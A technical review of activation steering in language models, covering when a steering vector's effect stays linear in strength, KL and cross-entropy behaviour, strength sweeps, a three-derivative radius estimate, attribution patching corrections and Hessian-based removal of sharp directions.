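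Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered towards twelve concepts, such as joy, evil and medicine, usually at a middle layer, and plotted the eight tokens that were most likely at a strength of 200. Most of these tokens showed the bump and a few kept rising. The theory predicts that the tokens with the largest M will come to dominate. This generally didn't happen when steering acted at middle layers, but it did at the final layer, where the theory's assumption of linear logits is closest to true.

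One experiment measured whole concepts by sampling 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and having another model, Gemma 3 12B, judge whether the concept was present. The curves were mostly S-shaped, although the appendix describes this prediction only as "more often true than false". Curves were more erratic for early layers and for Llama 2. Sometimes the model drifted into producing punctuation. One curve for "evil" rose early, dipped and rose again because the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter judge prompt removed much of the early rise, so a bend in a measured steering curve can come from the judge as well as from the model.

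Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that very strong steering affects a real transformer differently from their simplified model. If the push comes before the final normalisation, the skip connections carry αv to the end, while normalisation inside each later layer bounds that layer's update. For very large α, the vector that reaches the output matrix is just the normalised steering vector, so the logits stop growing and no longer depend on the prompt. Logits are therefore exactly linear in α only when the push comes after the final normalisation. With an earlier push, they can be roughly linear at first but must eventually flatten out.

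### Why KL divergence has no linear range

Researchers often measure the side effects of steering by the KL divergence between the unsteered and steered distributions,

KL(p‖p_α) = Σ_z p(z) log(p(z)/p_α(z)).

It is zero at α = 0 and never negative. Its slope there must also be zero, since otherwise a small step in one direction would make it negative. A first-order approximation therefore predicts no change for any steering vector, and computing the relative linearity error would require dividing by zero.

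The leading term of the divergence is ½α²Var(M), half the variance of the change in the logits. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) derives this term and uses it to penalise steering vectors for their effect on the output distribution instead of their length. It also notes that the approximation is only local and that neither the quadratic term nor the true divergence bounds the other. In the two-token example at α = 2, the quadratic term is 2.00 and the true divergence is 1.32. For a token with probability 0.001 whose logit alone rises by 10, the quadratic term is 0.05 and the true divergence is 3.13.

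KL divergence is also closely related to the errors in predicted log-probabilities. Substituting the formula for p_α into the definition gives an exact equation for a push after the final normalisation:

log p_α(z) − log p(z) = α(M(z) − E[M]) − KL(p‖p_α).

The first term on the right is the first-order prediction, so the remainder is minus the KL divergence. The KL divergence is the same for every token and never negative, so the linear prediction of a log-probability is never too low. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) describes the same fact geometrically. The KL divergence between two softmax distributions is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function and its tangent. Here the convex function is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator.

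### Cross-entropy can be linear or quadratic

Language models are trained to minimise cross-entropy, which is −log p_α(z) for the token z that actually comes next. By the equation above, steering changes it by −α(M(z) − E[M]) plus the KL divergence. For a single next token, the linear term usually dominates when α is small.

If many next tokens occur with exactly the probabilities p that the model assigns, M(z) − E[M] averages to zero over them, so the linear parts cancel and only the KL divergence remains. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse this case. Their law for the average cross-entropy is ½α² times the variance of M, averaged over contexts, and they conclude that steering necessarily makes the model worse.

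The conclusion depends on their assumption that the model fits the data perfectly. Without it, the slope of the average cross-entropy at α = 0 is the model's average of M minus the data's average of M. If the tokens that steering favours appear in the data more often than the model predicts, this slope is negative and a little steering lowers the loss. On a million tokens of web text, they found that cross-entropy was U-shaped around zero in all their models, with a plateau at large strengths. This suggests that the linear part is small for general web text, but doesn't rule out a useful one for specialised text that the model fits less well.

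In *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of readout in open models with roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden states at one layer, added random perturbations of several sizes, and ran the remaining layers. They then checked predictions from derivatives at the original hidden states against the true change in the loss.

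Their quadratic prediction is ½ΔhᵀKΔh, where K = JᵀFJ. J is the Jacobian of the logits, and F = diag(p) − ppᵀ contains the softmax's second derivatives. *FishBack* (2026) uses an equivalent matrix for steering. K contains only first derivatives of the network. As with the single neuron in the previous section, the full Hessian has another term containing the network's second derivatives, here multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. For KL divergence from the unperturbed model, this gradient is zero, so the network's second derivatives affect the divergence only from third order onward.

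For cross-entropy on the actual next token, the linear prediction was almost as good as the linear and quadratic terms together, and the quadratic term alone was much worse. For KL divergence, the quadratic prediction worked well for moderate perturbations, but the divergence was too small to measure reliably for the smallest ones. Taimeskhanov and colleagues find that cross-entropy changes quadratically, while Mudarisov and colleagues find that it changes mainly linearly. These results are compatible because the former average the loss over a large body of text and the latter predict how it changes for particular tokens.

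The second experiment is good evidence about the order of the leading term but weaker evidence about steering, because curvature may be much lower along a random direction than along a steering vector chosen for its strong effect. For cross-entropy, the quadratic prediction also leaves out the part of the Hessian that contains the network's second derivatives, so the test doesn't show that the full second-order term is small.

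Divergences have a linear term when they compare the steered model with something other than the unsteered model. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards a type of question and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, between the features active in the model and those typical of a target dataset. This divergence was roughly parabolic in α at the steered layer and at four later layers. Because steering was meant to bring the model closer to the target, the minimum could lie away from α = 0, and the slope at zero showed which way to steer.

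### From one forward pass to a whole answer

The derivatives so far describe one forward pass with the input held fixed. When a model writes an answer, it appends each new token to its input before predicting the next. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) contrasts this with teacher forcing, in which the model receives a prepared answer and predicts all its tokens in a single pass. Under teacher forcing, steering can't change the text the model reads, so a Taylor expansion can cover every position. In free generation, if steering changes one token, every later pass has a different input, and therefore a different function f and Jacobian.

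The chosen token isn't a smooth function of α either. If the model always picks the most likely token, a small push has no effect on the choice until another token becomes more likely, and then the choice changes abruptly. With random sampling, small changes in probability can add up over a long answer. Suppose steering has a 1% chance of changing the sampled token at each step, even when the steered and unsteered runs use the same random numbers. After 200 tokens, about 87% of answers will have diverged.

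Errors also build up when we predict the probability of one fixed answer. Its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. For a push after the final normalisation, the remainder at each token is minus a KL divergence, so the errors all have the same sign and can't cancel. In the two-token example at α = 0.1, the error for one token is 0.005. Over 100 such tokens it reaches 0.5, and the first-order prediction then overstates the probability of the whole answer by 65%.

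*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* measures the change in the distribution over whole answers with a sequence-level KL divergence, which averages the token-level divergences over text that the steered model generates. The method's quadratic penalty averages over text from the unsteered model, which is a second approximation on top of the Taylor expansion. A small penalty therefore doesn't guarantee a small change in the answers if steering leads the model into text where steering has a much stronger effect.

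In one experiment, Morise found little feedback from a single token. After steering Llama for one step, Morise fed it either the prepared next token or the one it had generated, and the model's internal features at the next step were nearly the same on average. But the measurement pooled a window of four tokens over many texts, so it could have missed occasional large changes. It also followed the effect for only one more step, while steering usually continues for the whole answer.

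Continuous steering can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a steered model as a teacher that supplies next-token probabilities for text written by an unsteered student. Applying the same steering throughout the model's own answers reduced average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 67.6% to 25.6% for one model based on Qwen3-8B, and from 64.1% to 62.2% for OLMo-3-7B-Think. Accuracy barely changed for Qwen3-4B. The models with the large losses also had the highest steering strengths, so it's unclear how much of the loss came from accumulated changes in the text and how much from excessive steering at each step.

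Scores for whole answers are limited at both ends of their range. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that the probability of a concept's tokens can rise while the tokens remain too unlikely to appear in the samples, so the measured score looks flat. At the top, a behaviour can't occur in more than 100% of answers. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) compares steering in chat with steering in agents, and finds from its fits that the effect isn't proportional to steering strength. The ratio of the two effects therefore depends on the strength used, and stops being meaningful near the ceiling. The paper instead compares the strengths needed to produce the same amount of the behaviour, which remains meaningful when the response is curved.

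## How can one test whether a push is small enough?

The bound from Taylor's theorem depends on K, the largest curvature along the path of the push, and K is hard to compute for a large model. A more direct test is to steer the model at several strengths and compare the results with the linear prediction. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for controlling language models, includes a Taylor bound for steering but still recommends testing a range of strengths, because higher-order effects become important as the strength grows. One can also estimate the linear range from derivatives at the unsteered hidden state, which takes less compute.

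### Sweeping the steering strength

A sweep tests one steering vector at one layer:

1. Fix the prompt, the tokens to steer, the readout and the tolerance.
2. Compute the slope Jv at the unsteered hidden state by automatic differentiation.
3. Run the model at strengths of both signs, doubling the size each time, and record how much the readout changes.
4. Compare each change with the prediction αJv and compute the relative linearity error.
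5. Plot the error against the size of α on logarithmic axes and check that it halves when α halves.
6. Repeat on many prompts and count how many stay within the tolerance at each strength. Averaging the readout over prompts first would let positive and negative remainders cancel.

Checking that the error halves when the push is halved also tests whether the gradient is correct. If someone computes the gradient at the wrong token, for example, the error levels off instead of shrinking. If the error falls by a factor of four each time the push is halved, the second-order term is close to zero and the third-order term dominates, as happens for an attention weight of 0.5. An error that is zero up to some strength and then rises abruptly suggests a kink.

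Suppose a readout changes by exactly 2α − 2α² + α³. Its slope at zero is 2, so the first-order prediction is 2α.

| Size of α | Predicted change | Change at +α | Error at +α | Change at −α | Error at −α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | ±0.100 | 0.095 | 4.9% | −0.105 | 5.1% |
| 0.1 | ±0.200 | 0.181 | 9.5% | −0.221 | 10.5% |
| 0.2 | ±0.400 | 0.328 | 18.0% | −0.488 | 22.0% |
| 0.4 | ±0.800 | 0.544 | 32.0% | −1.184 | 48.0% |
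| 0.8 | ±1.600 | 0.832 | 48.0% | −3.392 | 112.0% |

For a tolerance of 10%, the linear range runs from about −0.095 to 0.106. Near zero, the errors roughly double from row to row, as expected. At larger strengths, the errors for positive and negative α differ because the second- and third-order terms partly cancel when α is positive and add up when it is negative.

Steering in both directions also separates the even-order terms, which equal half the sum of the two changes, from the odd-order terms, which equal half their difference. At a strength of 0.4, half the sum is −0.32, which is the second-order term. Half the difference is 0.864, which is the linear prediction of 0.8 plus 0.064 from the third-order term. A study that reports only the gap between positive and negative steering can therefore make a model look more linear than it is. Here the gap is only 8% larger than the linear prediction,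 although the individual changes differ from their predictions by 32% and 48%.

At very small strengths, rounding becomes a problem instead. Many language models run in bfloat16, a number format with only eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so a logit near 20 can't change by 0.03. Rounding can also erase the push itself in any coordinate of the hidden state that it changes by less than half the gap between neighbouring numbers.

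Let a be the size of the readout's slope along v, b the size of its second derivative along v, and δ the largest rounding error in the measured change. The measured relative error can then be as large as about

δ/(a|α|) + b|α|/(2a).

Because the first term grows as |α| shrinks while the second falls, the worst-case error is smallest at |α| = √(2δ/b), where it equals √(2δb)/a. If a and b are both 1 and we read a logit near 20 in bfloat16, δ is 0.125 and the worst-case error is at least 50% at every strength, even if the model is nearly linear at small ones. In 32-bit precision, δ is about 0.000002 and the minimum is 0.2%, ignoring any rounding inside the model. A sweep should therefore use 32-bit arithmetic, and we should discard strengths at which the error rises as |α| shrinks.

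When the slope a is close to zero, the absolute error is more useful than the relative error. If the largest remainder in the sweep is 0.01 logits, the error hardly matters, even if the linear prediction was only 0.002 logits.

### A sweep in GPT-2

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez ran a test like this on GPT-2-style models. Their main prompt lists countries and their capitals and ends with "The capital of Spain is". They measured the logit of "Madrid" minus the logit of "London". At layer 7 and the last token, they added each of two directions, and also their sum, over a range of strengths. The relative linearity error was mostly below 0.20 across the plotted range, except near zero strength, where the error is inflated because its denominator is close to zero.

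The 0.20 line is a visual reference and doesn't come from theory. The slope also came from a straight line fitted to responses near zero, not from the gradient. This is a reasonable way to test whether the response is straight, but it can't detect a mismatch between the gradient and the response.

A second experiment did use the gradient. It pooled many layers, tokens, directions and strengths, and the measured changes in the logit difference mostly lined up with the predictions. Individual sweeps were less uniform. The four examples that Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez show are a good linear prediction, a mixed case, a site where the response was too weak for the relative error to mean much, and a site where the response was strongly nonlinear. A high overall agreement can therefore hide particular layers and tokens where the prediction fails. (Their error measure here divides by the measured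 change instead of the predicted one. If the prediction is 1.0 and the true change is 0.2, the relative linearity error is 80% but their measure gives 400%.)

They also tested superposition, which means that two pushes together have the same effect as the sum of their separate effects. The superposition error was also mostly below 0.20. For unit-length directions at right angles, the combined push is about 1.4 times as long as either one alone, so this test covers somewhat larger pushes than the single sweeps.

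A superposition test cannot replace a proportionality test, though, because to second order the superposition error depends only on the interaction between the directions, not on the curvature along each one. For example, the function x² + y² satisfies superposition exactly for a push along x and a push along y, at any strength, even though its response to each push is quadratic.

A third experiment took its pushes from 20 pairs of prompts, such as "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of France is". Each push was a multiple of the difference between the pair's hidden states at the last token, added at layer 10 of GPT-2 small. The gradient predicted the change in the logit difference well for most pairs. The absolute error grew as the push got stronger, but the median relative error stayed small over the tested range.

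These are good demonstrations that a linear range exists and that the gradient can predict effects inside it, but they cover a narrow set of conditions. The prompts are all about capital cities, the readout is always a logit difference, and the models are small and old. GPT-2's MLPs have no separate gate, so they lack the gate-times-value term that adds curvature in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The experiment on prompt differences also steers at a favourable place, since only one of the model's 12 blocks comes after the push. We can infer little about a middle layer of a larger model from a strength that stays below 0.20 there, especially without dividing the length of the push by the length of the hidden state.

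### A radius from three derivatives

A sweep needs a separate run for every combination of strength, vector and prompt. To screen many combinations, we can instead estimate where the linear range ends from the shape of the readout at α = 0.

Let c be the size of the readout's third derivative along v, alongside the slope a and the second derivative b. Near zero, the first-order effect has size a|α|, the second-order term has size (b/2)α² and the third-order term has size (c/6)|α|³. For a tolerance τ, we want the last two together to be at most τ times the first. Dividing by |α| gives the equation for the largest acceptable strength:

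(c/6)α² + (b/2)α = τa.

Its positive solution, the radius, is

α* = 4τa / (b + √(b² + (8/3)cτa)).

A steep slope increases the radius, and a large second or third derivative reduces it. If c is zero, the radius is 2τa/b. This is the formula from Taylor's theorem with K, the largest curvature anywhere on the path, replaced by b, the curvature at the start. The replacement makes the radius easy to compute but removes the guarantee.

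The readout in the table has a = 2, b = 4 and c = 6. For τ = 0.5, the equation becomes α² + 2α = 1, and the radius is 0.41. For negative strengths, the error reaches 50% exactly at this radius. For positive strengths, the second- and third-order terms have opposite signs, so the error doesn't reach 50% until α = 1. For any cubic with nonzero second and third derivatives, the radius is likewise exact for one sign of α and too cautious for the other.

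The formula ignores every term beyond the third, and real readouts aren't cubic. Sometimes this makes little difference. For an attention weight that starts at 0.001, the formula with τ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.79, measured as a rise in the key's score, and the true relative error there is 52%. But suppose the readout changes by α + max(0, α − 0.3), as it might when a ReLU unit switches on. At α = 0, b and c are both zero, so the formula gives an infinite radius, but the true relative error reaches 50% at a strength of 0.6.

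The radius can also be misleading when a is near zero. If a = 0.01, b = 0.1 and c = 0, then the radius at τ = 0.5 is 0.1, and the readout changes by at most 0.0015 over that distance. A small radius can therefore mean either that the readout is sharply curved or that it hardly responds to v at first order. In the second case, small errors in computing a also cause large relative errors in the radius. For near-zero slopes, Zhang and Wang recommend using bounds on the absolute error instead.

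This problem matters if the readout is a loss averaged over general text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that a well-trained model's average cross-entropy has almost no slope in most steering directions. Its radius would therefore be close to zero for nearly any vector. We should compute the radius separately for each input and report both a and α*.

### How well the radius predicts failure

The method comes from *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a 2026 post by a single author on the forum LessWrong. The author applied the formula to the loss in eight models. Six are transformers from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Pythia families, with 160 million to 3 billion parameters. The other two, Mamba1-130M and Mamba2-130M, use an architecture without attention. Each model received 120 inputs, and the steering vectors came from seven methods for finding directions, with random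 directions as a baseline.

For each direction and input, the author compared the predicted radius with the largest strength at which the measured response still passed a linearity test. Among examples where the radius could be resolved, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.49 to 0.80 across the models.

These correlations support using the radius to rank directions by how soon their effects become nonlinear. They don't show that the radius is the right size, because estimates that were all ten times too large could correlate just as well. On Gemma, a fit using all three derivatives was meaningfully better than one using the slope alone. There were too few samples to establish the same improvement for Pythia and Mamba.

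A strength of 1 was usually too large in the post's experiments. The post divides its results into 43 cells, each combining a model, a layer and a direction-finding method. The linearity test failed on 52% to 100% of the inputs in each cell, and on 92% in the median cell. A broader summary over all eight models gave a median of 89%. The post's default tolerance of 0.5 is lenient, so the linear prediction wasn't even roughly right for most inputs.

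However, the size of the push at a strength of 1 depends on the vector's length, so we can't turn the 92% figure into a limit on the relative push. The figure is still a good reason to distrust a strength of 1 as a default. It doesn't conflict with the mostly small errors in GPT-2, which were measured with a different readout and over a different range of strengths. A logit difference avoids the curvature that the softmax adds to a loss.

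The author describes the radius as a property of the model's response along a direction and not of the method that produced the direction. This follows from the formula, since any two directions with the same a, b and c have the same radius. It also suggests a simple habit that the post recommends to researchers: publish the radius at two tolerances next to every steering strength. A strength beyond the radius may still work, but linearity alone no longer explains why. (When the author used the radius to choose strengths, the results were mixed.)

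According to the post, each derivative takes about one pass of automatic differentiation. Zhang and Wang timed the second derivative on Pythia-410M and found that it took 2.8 times as long as a single backward pass. The computation can also go wrong without an obvious error. In RWKV-7, another non-transformer model, the slope looked normal but the second and third derivatives were about 1,000 times larger than expected. The author suspected that the model's specialised code was at fault and left the model out of the results.

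A sweep can catch such mistakes. For a small α, the second derivative is approximately

[f(h + αv) + f(h − αv) − 2f(h)] / α²,

which needs only ordinary runs of the model. Applied to the table at a strength of 0.4, it gives −4, the correct value. Two extra runs on a few prompts are a cheap check before relying on thousands of computed radii. As the post is a forum report of one person's experiments, the correlations and failure rates also need independent replication.

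### Attribution patching

Researchers also use first-order predictions to find out which parts of a model matter for a task. These predictions approximate the results of activation patching, which compares two prompts that differ in one detail, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and a version in which Mary gives the bag. Researchers run the model on the second prompt but replace one internal activation with its value from the first. If the model's prediction moves from "John" towards "Mary", that activation carries relevant information.

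Each replacement requires a separate run, and large models have many activations to replace. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a 1,024-token prompt. Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, proposed multiplying the difference between an activation's two values by the readout's gradient with respect to that activation. This estimates the effect of every replacement from two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda calculated that the method is about 30,000 times faster for all the attention heads in GPT-2-XL at every position in a 100-token prompt.

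In our terms, the push is the whole difference between two activations and the strength is 1. The prompts determine the size of the push, so we can't shrink it to improve the linear approximation. Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, like the output of one attention head, and bad for large ones, like a whole hidden state. Steering changes the whole hidden state, so this finding is discouraging. The 20 capital-city pairs in GPT-2 are a partial exception, but they involve very similar prompts and a push just before the last block.

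Attribution patching can be useful even when its estimates are the wrong size, if only their ranking matters. If every estimate is half the true effect, the ranking is still perfect. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2024), used it to score the connections between a model's components and then removed the least important ones. This method outperformed earlier automated ways of finding the part of a model that performs a task. In Zhang and Wang's experiments, rank correlations between estimated and true effects (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings) ranged from 0.35 to 0.72.

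#### Failures and repairs

The most serious failures are near-zero estimates for important components. Researchers usually check the highest estimates with real runs, which exposes overestimates, but they never check components whose gradient-based estimates are near zero. Kramár and colleagues identified two causes of these failures, one of which is attention saturation, which they repair by recomputing the softmax exactly.

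The second cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and if the two effects have opposite signs, an approximation that is quite accurate for each can be useless for their sum. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of +1. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, it estimates the total as 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

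Their repair for cancellation, GradDrop, removes one layer at a time from the gradient calculation and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Positive and negative effects are then less likely to cancel in every estimate. GradDrop requires one extra backward pass per layer. In Pythia-12B, it greatly improved the estimates for the three neurons with the worst original estimates on a factual prompt. Two of them had direct effects more than five times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have had another cause. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation depends on the prompt.

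The combined method, AtP*, still can't guarantee that it finds every important component. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random subsets of the components with low estimates and compare the average effects of subsets with and without a given component. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the size of any effect that the screening missed. The test assumes that the components' effects approximately add up, so it still relies on a weaker form of linearity.

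#### How much of the effect the gradient captures

The LessWrong post tested attribution patching at full strength in three model families. In every combination of model and layer with a clear enough signal, the estimate captured between 23% and 47% of the true effect. The part it missed was therefore larger than the estimate, with a relative linearity error (the missed part divided by the estimate) of about 113% at best and 335% at worst.

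We would expect an underestimate if many components start in a flat region and the push moves them out of it. The linear estimate was also too low for one attention head that Zhang and Wang examined in GPT-2. The head's true effect was 4.4 times the estimate, which ranked it 27th instead of 7th. Still, the first-order term can err in either direction, so multiplying every estimate by a fixed factor wouldn't be a safe correction.

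Zhang and Wang's reliability score can flag unreliable estimates without running the replacement. It is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate, or b/(2a) in the notation above for a push of strength 1. This is the relative linearity error that the second-order term alone would produce. If we ignore the third derivative, the score is below a tolerance τ exactly when the radius exceeds 1.

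They tested the score on 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A score above 0.3 flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of those whose true relative error exceeded 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had an error that large. These figures imply that about 3% of the unflagged components had errors above 50%, compared with 16% of all components. A low score is therefore fairly good evidence that the linear estimate is usable. An estimate with a high score may also be usable, but it should be checked. Excluding the quarter of components with the smallest pushes or the smallest effects, where relative errors are least meaningful, made the score work much better in all the tested models.

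The score can mislead when the push is large because it uses the second derivative at the starting point. For one task in Pythia-410M, the linear estimate's error on the five most important attention heads averaged 22% of the range of true effects. Adding the second-order term raised the error to 47%. Dividing the push into five steps and recomputing both derivatives at each step lowered it to 18%. For GPT-2 on the same kind of task, the five-step method cut the error from 18% to 3%.

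Dividing the push into steps also tests whether it is small enough. The predictions over enough small steps must add up to the true effect, because the integral of the slope is the total change. If the answer changes when we use more steps, the derivatives at the starting point weren't enough. On factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, however, the five-step method and another method that averages gradients at ten points both had an error of about 41%. Both methods should converge to the true effect, but their results agreed on a different answer. The cause may be very sharp changes along the path or a mismatch between the derivatives and the actual replacements, so we shouldn't attribute the whole 41% to ordinary second-order curvature.

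#### Correcting predictions with a few real runs

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors for many components on one prompt tend to have the same sign, so measuring a few of them can help correct the rest. They made real replacements for a small, representative sample of components and added the sample's median error to all the unmeasured estimates. They used the rest of the 256 replacements allowed per layer on the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this gave 17–26% less error than using the same computing time only on the components with the largest estimates.

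A component's error also tends to recur across prompts, so averaging linear predictions over many prompts doesn't remove it. On factual prompts, Zhang and colleagues took each component's average error from a few earlier prompts and added it to the average estimate on new ones. This reduced the error of the averages by 75–79% without any real replacements on the new prompts. Using the earlier measurements directly, without the gradient, was 6 to 15 times worse, so the linear estimates added useful information about the new prompts.

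One could calibrate a steering vector in the same way, by running it at the intended strength on a few prompts and adding the average remainder to the linear prediction for others. The experiments covered only neurons and attention heads, so the size of the benefit for steering vectors is unknown. The accompanying analysis does show that a correction improves the predicted average only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. A few calibration runs would therefore help little if the vector's remainder changes sign from prompt to prompt, and could make the predictions worse.

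## Why do some directions leave the linear range sooner than others?

Two steering vectors of the same length can have very different linear ranges, because a readout can curve sharply in one direction and hardly at all in another. For a scalar readout with Hessian H, the second-order term in the response to a push αv is ½α²vᵀHv. When v is a unit vector, vᵀHv is the second derivative along v. If v is an eigenvector of H, this equals its eigenvalue. Otherwise it is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the share of v's squared length along each of H's perpendicular eigenvectors.

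Suppose a hidden state has only two coordinates, x and y, and H has an eigenvalue of 100 along x and 1 along y. Suppose also that the readout's slope is 1 along both axes. The last column of the table gives the strength at which the second-order term reaches 10% of the first-order effect.

| Steering vector | Length | Slope | Second derivative | Strength at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along x | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.002 |
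| Along y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.200 |
| 3% of squared length along x, 97% along y | 1 | 1.158 | 3.97 | 0.058 |
| The same vector without its x component | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.97 | 0.203 |

The mixed vector points almost along y, but its small x component accounts for three-quarters of the second derivative along the vector. Removing that component shortens the vector by only 1.5% and makes its linear range 3.5 times as long.

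The benefit depends on the slopes, though. If the slope were 10 along x and 0.1 along y, removing the x component would eliminate 95% of the first-order effect. The linear range would shrink from 0.092 to 0.020, because the slope would fall by a larger factor than the second derivative.

### Removing the sharp part of a steering vector

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, applied this kind of removal to language models. They built their steering vectors by contrastive activation addition, which averages the difference in hidden states between paired examples with and without a behaviour. Their readout was a loss, the negative log-probability of a target token at the start of the answer, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the steering vector, averaged over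 prompts.

The hidden states had 3,584 or 4,096 coordinates, so the full matrix would have about 13 or 17 million entries. Lanczos iteration avoids building it. Starting from one direction, it multiplies by H, keeps the part of the result that is perpendicular to all earlier directions, and repeats. This reduces the problem to a small matrix whose eigenvectors approximate those of H, with the most extreme eigenvalues usually emerging first. Each step needs only the product of H with a direction u, which two gradients of the loss L can approximate:

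Hu ≈ [∇L(v + δu) − ∇L(v − δu)] / 2δ.

Azizi and colleagues used 12 prompts, 40 iterations and δ = 0.01, and the computation took about 40 seconds per layer on one GPU. They then subtracted the steering vector's components along the 15 eigenvectors whose eigenvalues were largest in absolute value, a step they call sharp removal.

This Hessian was calculated at the steered hidden state, with a strength of 1, so it measures how sensitive the steered model is to changes in the vector. To learn how far a linear prediction from the unsteered state holds, we would need the curvature along the whole path from h to h + αv.

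The experiments tested four behaviours on each of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, at three layers for each combination of model and behaviour, for a total of 36 conditions. The condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue, ranged from 50 to 3,727. The exact values are unreliable because Lanczos iteration estimates the smallest eigenvalues poorly. In one condition, the ratio rose from 766 with 20 iterations to 1,488 with 80. The estimates of the largest eigenvalues, which sharp removal uses, are more reliable.

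The steering vectors were more aligned with the 15 sharp directions than random vectors would be. These directions accounted for between 1% and 5% of each steering vector's squared length, compared with about 0.4% for a random vector.

According to the paper's abstract, sharp removal reduces the vector's own curvature by a median factor of four. But this figure is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the sixteenth largest, which ranged from 1.7 to 12.3. It compares the highest curvature any vector could have before removal with the highest any could have afterwards. With a ratio of 4, a vector with 3% of its squared length along the sharpest direction would lose only 8% of its curvature if the rest lay along directions as curved as the sixteenth. It could lose far more than three-quarters if the rest lay along much flatter directions. Calculating vᵀHv/‖v‖² before and after removal would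 give the true reduction.

#### Effects on behaviour

Azizi and colleagues also steered with the sharp component alone. The target token ended up less likely than an opposing token on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition, which they interpret as a reversal of the intended behaviour. But random directions produced the same result on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions. Only the highest rates for sharp directions, such as the 99–100% for Llama on two behaviours, were clearly above those for random directions.

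The results for generated text are stronger. The vectors did better after sharp removal in all 25 conditions, with 50 answers per condition. At one layer of Mistral, for example, a sentiment score that runs from −1 to 1 rose from 0.67 to 0.97. When the researchers repeated ten conditions with 200 answers each, the cleaned vectors again did better in all ten, although the smallest gain was 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. The cleaned vectors also did better on safety-related tests.

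Removing more directions doesn't always improve the results. In one condition on Qwen, removing only the sharpest direction gave most of the benefit. In one condition on Llama, the results were best with five directions removed and worse with 25.

It's less clear that the improvement comes from lower curvature. On Llama at a strength of 3, the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token distributions was about 19, and sharp removal cut it by a factor of three to four. A divergence of 19 means that token probabilities typically differ by a factor of e¹⁹, or about 180 million, so a local expansion is of very little use here. The original vector may have been too strong, in which case lowering its strength might also have helped. A fairer test would compare the original and cleaned vectors at strengths that give the same KL divergence, but the generation tests used one fixed strength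 per task.

The sharp component alone also produced a divergence of about 19. Azizi and colleagues conclude that this component, which makes up only 2.6% of the original vector's squared length, accounts for essentially all of that vector's divergence. But they rescaled the component before testing it. At the original vector's full length, the component would be about six times as long as it was within that vector, so the two divergences aren't directly comparable.

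### A sharp direction may simply be a strong one

Azizi and colleagues divide the steering Hessian into two parts:

H = α² × average of [JᵀFJ + Σ_j (∂L/∂z_j)∇²z_j].

The Gauss–Newton term, JᵀFJ, is the matrix from Mudarisov and colleagues' quadratic prediction. J is the Jacobian of the logits z, and F comes from the softmax. The sum contains the second derivatives of the logits, so it measures curvature inside the network.

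If the logits change exactly linearly with steering strength, the sum is zero but the Gauss–Newton term is usually nonzero. Along v, the Gauss–Newton term equals Var(M), the variance of the logit changes per unit of steering strength. A direction can therefore be sharp just because it has a large first-order effect on the logits.

Suppose two tokens are equally likely and their logits change exactly linearly with steering strength. Moving one unit along x raises the target token's logit by 20 relative to the other token's, and moving one unit along y raises it by 2. The loss then has second derivatives of ¼ × 20² = 100 along x and ¼ × 2² = 1 along y, the same curvatures as in the first example. Its slopes are −10 and −1, so the second-order term reaches 10% of the first-order effect at a strength of 0.02 along x and 0.2 along y. At both strengths, the logit gap has changed by 0.4 and the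 predicted loss has fallen by 0.2. The linear range is shorter along x only because each unit of movement changes the gap ten times as much, so the two ranges are equal when measured by the size of the effect.

Azizi and colleagues write that the Gauss–Newton term typically dominates. If so, their sharp directions are mainly those with large effects on the output, and we can infer little about nonlinearity inside the network from the size of an eigenvalue.

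One way to measure that nonlinearity is to calculate the steering Hessian for two different target tokens and subtract one from the other. Both losses contain the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, which cancels in the subtraction. The result is, up to sign, the Hessian of the difference between the two tokens' logits, so it contains only the network's curvature. If that curvature were small along the sharp directions, the softmax would explain most of their sharpness.

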